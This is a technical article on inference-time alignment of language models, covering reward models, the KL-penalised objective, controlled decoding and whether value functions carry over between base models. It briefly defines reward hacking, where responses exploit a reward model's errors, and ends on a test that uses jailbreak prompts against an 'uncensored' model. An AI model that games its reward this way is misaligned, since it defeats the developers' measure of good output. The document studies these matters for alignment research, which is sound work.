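# Policy-specific value functions and policy-agnostic guidance in inference-time alignment of language models

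## Steering a language model without retraining it

Inference-time alignment refers to methods for making a language model's responses more helpful, less harmful or otherwise closer to what people want without changing the model's weights, the numbers set during training. These methods act while the model is producing a response or on the completed response. The usual alternative is fine-tuning, in which developers change the weights by training the model further.

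A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Given a prefix, which is the prompt x plus any part of the response written so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A program draws one token from that distribution, appends it to the prefix and runs the model again, until it draws a token that marks the end. The probability of a whole response y is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. In reinforcement learning, a policy is any rule that turns a situation into probabilities over next actions. A language model is such a rule, so "policy" here means a language model. The base model is the frozen policy that a method tries to steer.

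Training on web text teaches a model to continue text rather than answer questions. For example, a model asked for the capital of France may continue with the same question about Germany and Italy (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Developers correct this by training the model on examples of instructions and good responses. These examples teach the model much less about which of two acceptable answers people would prefer, so developers use reward models for that.

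### Reward models and the KL penalty

Comparing two responses is often easier than writing an ideal one. Developers therefore sample two responses to the same prompt, ask a person or another AI system which is better, and repeat this over many prompts (about 33,000 for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained this way). They then fit a reward model, usually a language model with an added layer that outputs a single number r(x, y) for a prompt and a complete response. The link between that number and the recorded choices is normally the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952:

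P(A preferred to B | x) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A one-point gap in reward means the judge prefers A about 73% of the time, and a two-point gap means 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Because the formula uses only gaps, adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves these probabilities unchanged, so the zero point of the reward is arbitrary.

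Maximising this number without restraint would go wrong, because the reward model is an imperfect stand-in for human judgement. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for holding the policy back: it should stay near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it should keep some variety instead of collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. The standard objective therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the base model. Write p for the base model and π for the policy one is looking for:

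maximise E[r(x, y)] − (1/λ) · KL(π ‖ p)

The average E runs over responses drawn from π. The KL divergence is the average, over the same responses, of log π(y | x) − log p(y | x), so it is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they part. The guidance strength λ sets the exchange rate: a larger λ makes drifting cheaper. (Notation varies between papers. Rafailov and colleagues write β for the weight on the penalty, which makes their β equal to 1/λ, while other authors write β for λ itself.)

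This problem has an exact solution, which I will call q:

q(y | x) = p(y | x) · exp(λ r(x, y)) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is the sum of p(y | x) · exp(λ r(x, y)) over all possible responses, and it makes the probabilities add up to one. Multiplying the objective by λ and collecting the logarithms gives log Z(x) − KL(π ‖ q). The first term does not depend on π, and the KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when π equals q, so q is optimal.

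Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*. A base model has two possible responses to a political question, a left-leaning one with probability 0.9 and a neutral one with probability 0.1. The user values them at 1 and 2. With λ = 1, the optimal policy gives them probabilities of 0.77 and 0.23, so it still usually produces the response the user values less. The formula multiplies the odds of the higher-reward response by exp(λ × reward gap), here about 2.7, but the base model's odds were nine to one against that response. Raising λ to 3 would change the probabilities to roughly 0.31 and 0.69, but it would also move the policy further from the base model and make it more vulnerable to errors in the reward model. No finite λ can produce a response to which the base model gives zero probability.

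### Two ways to approximate the optimum

The distribution q is easy to write down but hard to sample from, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are more than 10^400 possible responses of a hundred tokens. Wang and colleagues point out that fine-tuning and guided decoding both approximate the same q.

Fine-tuning builds the approximation into the weights. In proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm, the model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm subtracts the drift penalty and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, solves the closed form for the reward, which gives (1/λ) · log(q/p) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula, so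 developers can fit the policy to the preference pairs without a separate reward model. In *SimPO*, Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) used the average log-probability per token as the reward, required the preferred response to score higher by a set margin, and dropped both the reference copy of the base model and the explicit KL penalty. They report that the divergence stayed low anyway, which they credit partly to a small learning rate and varied data.

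Inference-time alignment keeps p frozen and spends the effort during generation. The finest-grained version is token-level guidance. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) gives the common rule, in which each candidate for the next token gets a probability proportional to

p(token | prefix) · exp(λ · score(prefix + token))

The normalising sum now covers only the vocabulary, so it is small enough to compute at every step. Methods differ mainly in how they obtain the score.

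Blockwise selection adds a block of tokens at each step. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2024) illustrates it with four continuations of four tokens each. The base model samples all four, a scorer ranks them, and the method adds the best one to the response. This repeats until a selected block contains the end marker.

If the block is the entire response, the method becomes best-of-N, in which the base model writes N complete responses independently and the system returns the one with the highest reward. Lambert notes that related techniques often run behind the "Pro" tiers of chat products, which use extra computation per query. Best-of-N has no λ, but N similarly controls how far the method can move from the base model. Mudgal and colleagues use the bound log N − (N − 1)/N on this distance, which is 0.64 for four samples and 3.17 for sixty-four. *Guided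 Speculative Inference for Efficient Test-Time Alignment of LLMs* (Geuter, Mroueh and Alvarez-Melis, 2025) builds on a softened variant, which draws one of the candidates with probability proportional to exp(λ × reward) instead of always taking the top one. This variant gets closer to q as the number of samples grows.

How well best-of-N performs depends on the measure. Earlier theoretical work analyzed expected true reward and found best-of-N suboptimal and vulnerable to reward hacking, meaning responses that score well by exploiting the reward model's errors. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) instead analyzed the win rate, the share of pairwise comparisons that a method's responses win. They proved that best-of-N with a well-chosen N has an optimal win rate under minimal conditions on the base model and the reward model.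 I find the win rate the more natural measure here because reward models learn from comparisons.

Every selection method is limited to responses that the base model can write, which *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) describes as a fundamental weakness. According to Hanneke, Wang and Xu's *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026), if the base model writes a good response with probability at least γ, then (1/γ) · log(1/ε) samples are enough to include a good one with probability 1 − ε. For a model that succeeds one time in ten, about 46 samples are enough for 99% certainty, but the reward model still has to pick a good response from among them.

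The remaining option is correction, in which a separate model rewrites the finished response to improve it. The corrector can change wording that would stay the same however many times the base model was sampled.

### From whole responses to the next token

Best-of-N uses the reward model as it was trained, to score complete responses. Token-level guidance and blockwise selection require scores for partial responses, including those that have barely begun.

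In principle, we can compute the next token's probability from q by dividing the total probability of all responses that begin with the prefix and that token by the total probability of all responses that begin with the prefix. But both totals are sums over every possible continuation, and the number of continuations grows exponentially with their length. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, give this as the reason nobody can compute the exact token-by-token version of q.

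Rashid and colleagues proved that a reward model can fit preferences over complete responses perfectly and still assign any value to incomplete ones, so the obvious shortcut of scoring unfinished text with the reward model has no guarantee of working. Their extreme case is a reward model that outputs zero for every prefix and the correct reward for the complete response. This model explains the preference data as well as any other, but using it for guidance would leave the base model's probabilities unchanged at every step except the last, when almost all of the response is already fixed.

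To guide the choice of the next token, a value function predicts the reward that the finished response will earn if a given policy writes the rest. The prediction depends on that policy because a different model would finish the same prefix differently, and the following sections examine the difficulty this causes. In controlled decoding, the value function learns from the base model's own completions, and Rashid and colleagues say that each new base model requires new completions and new training. In *DIFFPO*, Chen, Chai and colleagues (2025) blame "policy-specific value functions" for the limited scalability of inference-time alignment and present their own corrector as "policy-agnostic".

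### Three senses of "policy-agnostic"

The label is less precise than it looks, and authors use it and its near-synonym "model-agnostic" for at least three properties.

One is practical portability, which means a developer can attach the method to a new base model without retraining anything. Chen and colleagues mean this when they describe training a single corrector and applying it to all base models. Portability does not guarantee that the method works equally well on every base model.

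A score can also be policy-agnostic in the sense that it doesn't depend on which model wrote the response. A reward r(x, y) has this property because it is a function of the text alone. A value function lacks it by definition, since its correct output for a prefix depends on the model that will finish the response.

The last is black-box access, meaning the method needs only text from the base model, not its weights or token probabilities. *Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) uses "model-agnostic" in this sense, for methods that require only the ability to draw samples. Black-box methods matter for commercial models that customers can reach only through an interface that returns text.

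A method can have some of these properties without the others. A value function trained on one model's completions is portable if a developer can attach it to another model with no further work, but it still isn't independent of the model it was trained on. Using it for blockwise selection requires only samples, so black-box access is enough, but the scores still predict outcomes for the original model rather than the new one. Token-level guidance from a reward model uses a score that is independent of the base model, but applying it requires the base model's next-token probabilities.

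Best-of-N has all three properties, so it is the natural baseline for methods described as policy-agnostic. But a reward model whose scores don't depend on the base model is not necessarily equally accurate on every model's output. Hanneke and colleagues note that theorists may measure a reward model's error as an average over responses from the base model, and that average can change when the base model does. A reward model that ranks one model's answers well may be less accurate on answers from a stronger model or one with a different style.

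### When the base model changes

Developers replace base models often, and the methods above differ in how much work must then be redone. Fine-tuning has to start again. *Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) makes this point about flow-matching models, a class of generative models outside language, whose alignment does not carry over when the base model is updated. For language models, the training data may also need replacing. In one set-up, Meng and colleagues had each model write five new responses per prompt and built preference pairs from the best and worst, so that the training data would resemble the model's own output. Large companies use longer training processes. Lambert describes many rounds of training for the leading models, and some developers now train around ten specialist models before merging their skills into one.

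A developer who uses best-of-N can keep the same reward model when the base model changes, perhaps after checking that its rankings still hold. A corrector might carry over just as easily if it can handle the new model's mistakes. The case of a value function is less clear. In theory its forecasts are wrong as soon as a different model generates the text, but they can be somewhat wrong and still rank the options correctly. This leaves open what a developer must redo in practice when the base model is replaced.

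## What a value function predicts, and why it belongs to one model

The value of a prefix is the average final reward when a stated policy writes the rest. For a base model p and a prefix s,

V(s) = E[r(x, y)], where p writes every token of y after s

Once the response is complete, V(s) is the reward. Before that point, a half-finished proof has a high value if p usually completes such proofs correctly and a low one if p usually makes a mistake on the next line. Because the value depends on the policy, *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov et al., 2026) defines a separate value for each one. The reward is 1 for a safe response and 0 for an unsafe one, so the value is the probability that the finished response will be safe.

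The optimal policy q requires a slightly different quantity. Because q multiplies the probability of each complete response by exp(λ × reward), the average has to run over those exponentials:

V_soft(s) = (1/λ) · log E[exp(λ r(x, y))], where p again writes the rest

The logarithm and the factor 1/λ only convert the result back into units of reward. In terms of soft values, q's probability for the next token is

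q(token | s) = p(token | s) · exp(λ · V_soft(s + token)) / exp(λ · V_soft(s))

The denominator is the same for every candidate token, so this is the usual token-level rule with the soft value as the score, and it reproduces q exactly. *Q♯* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) derives the same identity by working backwards from the last token. The derivation is short because adding a token to a prefix has only one possible outcome.

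The soft value is never lower than the plain value, and the gap widens as the rewards of the completions spread out. If every completion earns 0.6, both values are 0.6. If one completion in twenty earns 1 and the rest earn 0, the plain value is 0.05, but the soft value at λ = 5 is 0.42. The higher value is appropriate because guidance will continue after this token and can steer towards the rare good completion. The soft value equals the highest expected reward minus KL penalty that any policy could achieve from s onwards. It approaches the plain value as λ shrinks to zero.

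Plain and soft values can rank the same options differently. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, going left always earns 0.1, while going right earns 1 with probability 0.05 and otherwise nothing. The plain values are 0.1 and 0.05, so a policy guided by them favours going left and, at very large λ, always does so and earns 0.1. The soft value of going right exceeds 0.1 once λ is above about 1.4, and at very large λ the optimal policy always goes right and earns 1.

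Controlled decoding (CD) uses plain values, and Mudgal and colleagues prove that its rule is optimal. The two results are compatible because they concern different objectives. The CD objective evaluates one token at a time and assumes that the unguided base model will write everything afterwards. Mudgal and colleagues note that this is more restrictive than the whole-response objective behind PPO and DPO.

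Plain or soft, the value is an average over completions by the base model. If a developer replaces the base model, both change.

### Training on rollouts or on token probabilities

Mudgal and colleagues describe two ways to train the value function. CD-FUDGE adapts an earlier method, FUDGE, which Yang and Klein published in 2021. The base model writes a complete response to each training prompt and the reward model scores it. Training then moves the prediction at every prefix of that response towards that single score, by minimising

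½ · Σ over prefixes (V_θ(prefix) − r(x, y))²

where V_θ is the network being trained. One rollout is weak evidence about a prefix, since it shows one ending out of many. But squared error is smallest at the mean, so over many rollouts the best prediction for a prefix is the average reward of the rollouts that pass through it. Mudgal and colleagues prove that, under regularity conditions, this training converges to a stationary point of the loss that one would minimise if the true values were available. The proof requires rollouts from the base model. With rollouts from another model, the same procedure would fit the other model's values.

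CD-Q relies on the Bellman identity, which links the value of a prefix to the values one token later:

V(s) = Σ over tokens z of p(z | s) · V(s + z)

At the end marker, V(s) is the reward. For each training prefix, CD-Q computes the right-hand side with the current network, holds the result fixed as a target, and adjusts the network to bring the left-hand side closer to it. The reward first affects the estimates at the last token, then those at earlier tokens over many updates. The training responses can come from any source, because the identity holds at every prefix. But each target includes p(z | s), so CD-Q needs the base model's next-token probabilities at every training prefix. A developer who changes the base model can keep the training text but has to compute new targets.

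Neither method easily produces an accurate scorer. When the reward was the length of the response, CD-FUDGE's predictions were much noisier than CD-Q's, and Mudgal and colleagues suspect that this is why CD-FUDGE did worse in blockwise selection. On a test set of human preferences between complete responses, both value functions identified the preferred response about 63% of the time, compared with 71% for the reward model used to train them. A complete response's value should equal its reward, so this gap is due to training error rather than uncertainty about how the response will end.

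Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering*, object to giving every prefix of a response the same target. They found that networks trained this way tend to predict nearly the same value at every token, so the predictions barely distinguish between candidates. Their alternative loss requires only that the predictions along a response average to its reward. With the small model Qwen3-1.7B, it raised the average reward on an instruction-following test from 3.13 to 5.53. However, many different sets of predictions have the same average, so the loss does not force the prediction at a given prefix to equal that prefix's value. It may therefore improve guidance without making the value estimates more accurate.

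At generation time, CD uses V_θ(s + z) as the score of candidate token z in the token-level rule. Blockwise selection uses only the order of the scores.

### Two models and one opening

Attaching one model's value function to another can go wrong, as a small example shows. Suppose two models each start half their responses with opening A and half with opening B. After B, the response always earns a reward of 0.6. After A, one more token decides whether the response earns 1 or 0. Model 1 picks the higher-reward token 90% of the time, and model 2 picks it 30% of the time.

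The plain value of A is therefore 0.9 for model 1 and 0.3 for model 2, while B is worth 0.6 to both. Without guidance, model 2 earns 0.45 on average. We then guide only its choice of opening, with λ = 5. With its own values, the weights on A and B are exp(1.5) ≈ 4.5 and exp(3) ≈ 20, so it chooses A 18% of the time and earns about 0.55. With model 1's values, the weight on A rises to exp(4.5) ≈ 90, so model 2 chooses A 82% of the time and earns about 0.35, less than without guidance. Model 1's values are correct for model 1, but they steer model 2 towards an opening that model 2 cannot finish well.

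Einbinder and colleagues give a general bound on this kind of damage. If no candidate's value is off by more than η, the next-token distribution moves by at most tanh(λη/2) from the intended one in total variation distance, which is the largest difference in the probability that two distributions assign to any event. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change the distribution, so the error in the example can be treated as 0.3 too high for A and 0.3 too low for B. The bound is then tanh(0.75) ≈ 0.64, which equals the move from 18% to 82%. At λ = 10 the same error would move the distribution by 0.91, so steering harder makes the guided model more sensitive to a borrowed value function.

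Their own method replaces the exponential weights with a filter. It blocks every token whose value is below a threshold c and leaves the relative probabilities of the others unchanged, so an error in a token's value matters only if it moves the token across the threshold. With c = 0.5 and model 2's own values, the filter blocks A and model 2 earns 0.6. With model 1's values, the filter blocks neither opening and model 2 earns 0.45, the same as without guidance.

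The filter's guarantee also depends on using values that belong to the model writing the response. When the base model writes, its true values form a martingale, meaning that the expected value after the next token equals the current value. Einbinder and colleagues use this property to bound the share of safe responses that the filter disturbs. If the base model answers every prompt safely 90% of the time and c is 0.3, the bound is about 4.8% of safe responses. Model 1's values lose the martingale property when model 2 writes. For example, opening A has a value of 0.9 under model 1, but model 2's responses after that opening average 0.3. Errors in a trained value function can also break the property, so Einbinder and colleagues give a procedure for choosing c from held-out safe responses by the base model. A developer who changes the base model would need new responses for this procedure,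 but collecting them is much less work than training a new value function.

### Guidance changes the policy as well

The calculation above applies guidance only to the opening. In practice guidance continues, so the guided model rather than the base model generates the rest of the response. After opening A, guidance at the last token with λ = 5 raises model 2's chance of the good ending from 30% to 98%. A is therefore a good opening for a guided model 2, and its plain value of 0.3 is far too low.

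Soft values take the later guidance into account. Opening A has a soft value of 0.98 under model 1 and 0.76 under model 2, and opening B has 0.6 under both, so A now has the higher value under both models. At the last token, value equals reward, so the only remaining mismatch is in the scores for the opening. The table gives the results for model 2 when guidance covers both choices. The last column is the quantity that q maximises.

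| Scores for the opening | Chance of A | Expected reward | KL from base model | Reward − KL/λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance at either choice | 50% | 0.45 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Model 2's soft values (optimal) | 69% | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| Model 1's soft values | 87% | 0.93 | 1.27 | 0.68 |
| Model 2's plain values | 18% | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.59 |
| Model 1's plain values | 82% | 0.91 | 1.13 | 0.69 |

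Model 1's soft values rank the openings correctly but overstate A's advantage. Guided by these values, model 2 gets more reward than the optimal policy but drifts 50% more. Measured by the objective, using model 1's values loses only about 7% of the gain from guidance. However, if model 2 reached the good ending less than about 13% of the time, B would be the better opening even with full guidance, and model 1's soft values would rank the two wrongly.

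Model 2 also does better with model 1's plain values than with its own. Unguided model 1 usually finishes A well, and so does guided model 2, so model 1's values happen to be closer to those of guided model 2. *Rewarding Progress* (2024) makes a related point about training and search for mathematical reasoning. If the base model almost always fails, its values are close to zero everywhere and cannot separate good steps from bad ones. The paper therefore measures progress by the success rate of a different policy, called a prover. Not every policy works as a prover, and a very weak one has the same problem as a weak base model.

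Chakraborty, Ghosal and colleagues (2024) argue in *Transfer Q* that CD uses the values of the base policy when it should use those of the guided policy. Sampling from the guided policy would require the very values one is trying to find, so they replace it with a model already fine-tuned for the desired reward, for example with DPO. At each step, the method takes ten candidate tokens, has the fine-tuned model complete the response after each, scores the ten results with the reward model, and weights the candidates by the exponential of their scores. If the available model was tuned for another reward, the method also multiplies each score by a probability ratio that corrects for the difference.

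Chakraborty and colleagues prove that the expected reward is at most β · KL(ρ* ‖ p) below the highest possible, where ρ* is the policy with the highest reward, p is the base model, and β is the weight on the KL penalty in the earlier fine-tuning. For example, if the base model writes the best response one time in a thousand, the KL term is log 1000 ≈ 6.9, so with β = 0.1 the shortfall is at most 0.69. The guarantee is therefore strongest when β was small enough for the fine-tuning to move the model far towards the reward.

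In the Transfer Q* experiments, GPT-4 compared responses to 300 prompts in each of three set-ups. Transfer Q* won or tied 65 to 67% of comparisons with CD and 70 to 77% of comparisons with the fine-tuned model alone. The comparison with CD is weak evidence because no code for CD was available and the experiments used an approximation without a trained value module. Transfer Q* also draws its candidate tokens from the fine-tuned model, so it starts from text that is already aligned. Hu and colleagues obtained worse results with two small models, where Transfer Q* improved harmlessness but scored below the unguided model on instruction-following. They attribute this to the high variance of scoring candidates by sampled continuations. Transfer Q* also loses much of the convenience of inference-time alignment if a developer has to find or train a fine-tuned model first.

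Soft values avoid this circularity with less compute, since they describe generation under guidance but require only completions from the base model. They are hard to estimate at large λ, because rare high rewards dominate the average and a small sample can miss them. With a success rate of 5%, twenty rollouts contain no success 36% of the time. Q♯ trains a network to predict the whole distribution of final rewards and computes the soft value from that distribution, so the same network works for many values of λ.

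A guided model also produces prefixes that the base model rarely writes, and a value function trained only on the base model's text may be inaccurate on them. In Q♯, the guided model therefore writes the first part of each training response and the base model finishes it. A second round of this data raised accuracy from 82.3% to 83.5% on validation problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math questions.

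On the GSM8K test set, Llama 3 8B solved 69.1% of problems unguided, 77.8% with CD and 78.4% with Q♯. The KL divergence from the unguided model was 6.39 for CD and 2.65 for Q♯. CD therefore achieved nearly all of the accuracy gain with plain values, and the main benefit of Q♯ was that it stayed closer to the unguided model. Q♯ also differs from CD in its loss and training data, so its soft values may not be the only cause of the improvement.

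### How small errors grow over a long response

A response may contain thousands of tokens, and guidance uses the value function at each one. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025) show in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* that errors that seem harmless at one token can add up. They work with the average E[exp(λ × reward)] from the definition of the soft value and measure error as a multiplicative factor, so ε = 0.1 means the estimate is within about 10% of the true value.

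In the first example from Rohatgi and colleagues, the base model writes random strings of the letters a, b and c, and the target distribution is uniform over strings without c. The estimated value is too high by a factor of 1 + ε whenever the latest letter is a, and exact otherwise. With ε = 0.1, the guided model picks the letter a 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. This difference is hard to notice in a string of 100 letters. In 10,000 letters, the guided model writes about 5,240 a's, while the target would produce about 5,000, with a standard deviation of 50. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that, for a response of H tokens, the total variation distance from the target grows at least in proportion to ε√H until it reaches a constant. The reward is still perfect because every string avoids c, but the error distorts the distribution, which the KL penalty is meant to preserve.

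In another of their examples, the estimate is always one token late, so it gives the value of the prefix before the latest token. The estimate is never wrong by more than a factor of two in this set-up, but it assigns the same score to every candidate. Guidance then has no effect, and the output is that of the base model.

Errors do not compound if the value estimates are what Rohatgi and colleagues call consistent, meaning that they are the base model's exact values for some other reward. Consistency requires the Bellman identity to hold under the probabilities of the model generating the text. Model 1's values therefore generally fail this condition when model 2 generates the text, even if they contain no training error.

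Their remedy is an algorithm called VGB, which can delete tokens as well as add them. The possible prefixes form a tree, with the empty response at the root and complete responses at the leaves. At each step, VGB stays put with probability one half and otherwise moves to a neighbouring prefix. Adding token z has weight p(z | s) times the estimated value of the longer prefix, and deleting the latest token has weight equal to the estimated value of the current prefix. If the value function overestimated an opening, its estimates for longer prefixes that start with that opening will be lower, and VGB will tend to backtrack.

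Rohatgi and colleagues prove that if every estimate is within a factor of 1 + ε and the reward of complete responses is exact, the distribution of VGB's complete responses can be made arbitrarily close to q. Errors at intermediate prefixes therefore do not bias the result, but they do increase the running time, since the number of steps per run grows roughly as H² · (1 + ε)⁴. Because some runs end at an incomplete response, the total number of steps is closer to H³, though a modification reduces it to about H².

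The theorem makes no assumption about the source of the estimates, so it covers values borrowed from another model. In the two-model example, E[exp(λ × reward)] after opening A is about 134 for model 1 and 45 for model 2, a factor of about three. The bound grows with the fourth power of this factor, so it allows about 76 times as many steps as exact values would need. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, the factor is at most exp(λ), which is 148 at λ = 5, but the fourth power of 148 is almost half a billion. With backtracking, borrowed values give correct results in principle, but the number of steps is practical only when the two models are fairly close.

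The experiments are small. In one, Qwen-2.5-0.5B wrote test cases for a Python function. VGB matched the target distribution of lengths better than ordinary token-level guidance (an error of 70 compared with 92) and performed about the same on two other measures. Rohatgi and colleagues acknowledge that the benefits mostly come with extra computation. They also prove that no efficient algorithm can give a useful guarantee based only on a small mean squared error in the soft values. Developers usually train value functions by minimising squared error, so they can't infer much from a low training loss about how guidance will behave over a long response.

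### The argument against transfer

The case for retraining a value function with every new base model combines mathematics with claims about how real models behave. Its steps are:

1. The value of a prefix is an average over the completions of one policy. This is a definition.
2. Training on a model's rollouts or token probabilities fits the values of that model. This is a theorem for CD-FUDGE under the stated conditions, and only approximately true of trained networks.
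3. A scorer that reads only the text gives one number per prefix, so it cannot be correct for two models whose values differ. This is a matter of logic.
4. The models that developers actually swap have substantially different values. This is an empirical claim.
5. Guidance with the wrong values gives a worse policy. It is a theorem that any departure from q lowers the objective, by exactly (1/λ) · KL(π ‖ q). How large the loss is in practice is an empirical matter.

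*Know What You Don't Know* (Park, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence on how much values differ between language models. Process reward models score the intermediate steps of a chain of reasoning, and people often read such a score as the probability that the final answer will be correct. Park and colleagues define this probability for a specific language model and estimate it by sampling the model's continuations from each prefix and counting the correct ones. They compared these estimates with the scores of one process reward model, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, on text from six language models. The average gap between predicted and observed success ranged from 0.10 for Qwen-2.5-7B to 0.28 for Llama-3.2-1B on a standard set of mathematics problems, and from 0.24 to 0.51 on harder competition problems. They find these gaps unsurprising, because the chance of success depends on the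 language model and the scorer does not receive the model as an input.

These figures support the claim that values differ between models, but each model wrote its own prefixes, so some of the variation may come from the prefixes rather than from the model completing them. A better-controlled test would give several models the same prefixes and compare their success rates.

The evidence on how much wrong values hurt is more favourable to transfer. Park and colleagues note that best-of-N and beam search use only the order of the scores, so a scorer can be far too optimistic and still select the same responses. Token-level guidance also uses the distances between scores, but it is unaffected by errors that all candidates share, so a borrowed value function that overrates every continuation of a prefix by 0.3 does no damage. The harmful errors are those that differ between candidates at the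 same prefix, as in the choice between A and B, and calibration figures do not measure them.

A value function can sometimes help a model even if it wasn't trained on that model's rollouts. Hu and colleagues trained their value models on existing collections of prompts and responses instead of sampling from the models they wanted to guide, so the values reflect whoever wrote those responses. Guidance still raised Qwen3-1.7B's average reward from 1.81 to 5.53 on instruction-following and from −6.47 to 16.25 on a test of harmful requests. Mudgal and colleagues also report that controlled decoding performed on par with best-of-N after they swapped the base model and kept the old value function. Mathematically, a value function borrowed from one model is generally wrong for another, but that doesn't mean the errors are large enough to make retraining worthwhile.

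## Tests of value functions on models they were not trained for

Rashid et al. and Chen et al. both treat retraining for each base model as a drawback of value functions, but only experiments can show how much harm skipping it does. A complete experiment would run the new model without guidance, with the old value function, and with a value function trained by the same recipe on the new model's own completions. Comparing the first two runs shows whether the old function still helps. The third is needed to measure what retraining would add, but most published tests omit it.

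### Moving to a larger or smaller model

Mudgal and colleagues asked how often a company that frequently changes its base model would have to retrain its value function. They used CD-Q to train a value function for PaLM 2-XXS, a small Google model, and then used that function to guide two larger models from the same family. The reward was reply length for PaLM 2-S, and helpfulness and harmlessness for PaLM 2-XS. Both guided models did about as well as best-of-N.

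Mudgal and colleagues did not train a value function on either of the larger models, so neither result measures how much performance was lost in the transfer. When length is the reward, much of the task is delaying the end-of-sequence token, and a reply that ends early gets a low reward whichever model wrote it. The helpfulness test is more demanding, but its comparison with best-of-N is hard to interpret. Controlled decoding did worse than best-of-N on PaLM 2-XXS, the model the value function was trained for, but matched it on the new model. The value function is unlikely to have improved when moved to a different model, so something else about the comparison must have changed.

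Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested a wider range of sizes in *Evolutionary Guided Decoding*. Like Q♯, their method, iterative value refinement, trains on text from the guided model. It samples four responses per prompt from the base model and trains a network on them as CD-FUDGE does. It then guides the base model with this network, samples new responses, and trains again. On a dialogue task, the second round raised the average reward from 2.8 to 3.1, and a third round added only 0.05. On summarisation, the second round added 0.05. These gains are modest evidence that a value function works better when its training data come from the policy that will use it, although the second round also supplied more data.

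For the transfer test, Liu and colleagues trained a value function on data from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, an open-weight Meta model with 3 billion parameters, and used it to guide that model and two others with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. They used blockwise beam search, which keeps B partial responses at a time, samples B continuations of each, scores all B² results and keeps the best B. The average reward on an instruction-following task rose from −7.71 to 3.78 for the 1B model, from 1.56 to 13.34 for the 3B model and from 7.67 to 20.42 for the 8B model. The 1B and 8B models gained 11.5 and 12.8, about as much as the 11.8 gained by the model that supplied the training data. A value function trained on data from the 8B model might have guided that model better, but Liu and colleagues did not train one.

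In mathematics the results depend more on the size of the new model. In *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used Qwen models that had learned to write long chains of reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model. Models of four sizes, from 1.5B to 32B parameters, attempted 45,000 problems. The researchers cut these attempts at random points and had the 1.5B model finish each one, which produced 2.5 million labelled completions. The training data therefore included openings written by the larger models, but the value function learned to predict how often the 1.5B model would finish them correctly.

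The search samples blocks of 4,096 tokens, keeps the ones with the highest values, and ends with a vote among the finished answers, weighted by their values. The table compares its average accuracy on four high-school competitions with that of a plain majority vote among the same number of samples.

| Guided model | Samples per problem | Majority vote | Value-guided search | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
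| 1.5B (source of the values) | 256 | 39.7% | 45.7% | 6.0 |
| 7B | 128 | 50.5% | 56.4% | 5.9 |
| 14B | 64 | 59.6% | 61.0% | 1.4 |

The gain persists with the 7B model but mostly disappears with the 14B model. On AIME 2025, one of the four competitions, the guided 14B model scored 59.6%, compared with 67.0% for majority voting, a difference of about two problems out of thirty. Wang and colleagues suspect that the 14B model's reasoning differs too much from the text on which they trained the value function. Their filtering may also have contributed, because they removed the roughly 10% of problems for which the 1.5B model produced no correct completion, and a 14B model would most need help on those problems. The smaller number of samples and higher starting accuracy make the 14B result even harder to interpret.

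Guidance may also account for less of the gain at 7B than it seems to. With the 1.5B model, weighting the final vote by value, without any search, raised accuracy to 43.2%, and this increase was more than half of the total improvement. The value of a finished answer doesn't depend on which model would have continued it. The main results for the 7B and 14B models include no weighted vote without search, so they don't separate the effect of judging finished answers from the effect of steering unfinished ones.

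Wang and colleagues also ran the search with Math-Shepherd, an older scorer built on the Mistral 7B model and trained on rollouts from other models. The 1.5B model scored 41.6% with Math-Shepherd, compared with 39.7% with majority voting and 45.7% with the value function trained on its own rollouts. Math-Shepherd therefore gave about a third of that value function's gain over majority voting. This is the weakest transfer result and the only one that crosses model families. Wang and colleagues think the long chains of reasoning were unlike the text Math-Shepherd was trained on. If so, Math-Shepherd could have done badly even if the 1.5B model and the models that produced Math-Shepherd's training rollouts had identical values.

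### Keeping the old values after more training

A developer may also change the base model by training it further. Mudgal and colleagues fine-tuned PaLM 2-XXS with DPO for helpfulness and harmlessness, then guided it with the value function they had already trained for the original model. Choosing among eight blocks at each step with the DPO model gave about the same win rate and total KL divergence as choosing among thirty-two with the original model. With four candidates, the combination of DPO and the value function did about as well as best-of-four from the DPO model.

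Their figures also show that this took little steering. The total KL divergence was about 5, with DPO and block selection each contributing 2.5. Choosing one of eight blocks adds at most 1.2, so a typical response must have consisted of about two blocks. The second choice was therefore between complete or nearly complete responses, and comparing those requires very little information about the model.

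Liu and colleagues ran a more informative test with two versions of the same 8B Llama model, the official one and an "uncensored" one that complies with harmful requests more often. They trained a value function on each version and tested both functions with both models, which supplies the missing control. They used 200 jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a model into answering harmful questions, and a safety classifier judged the responses.

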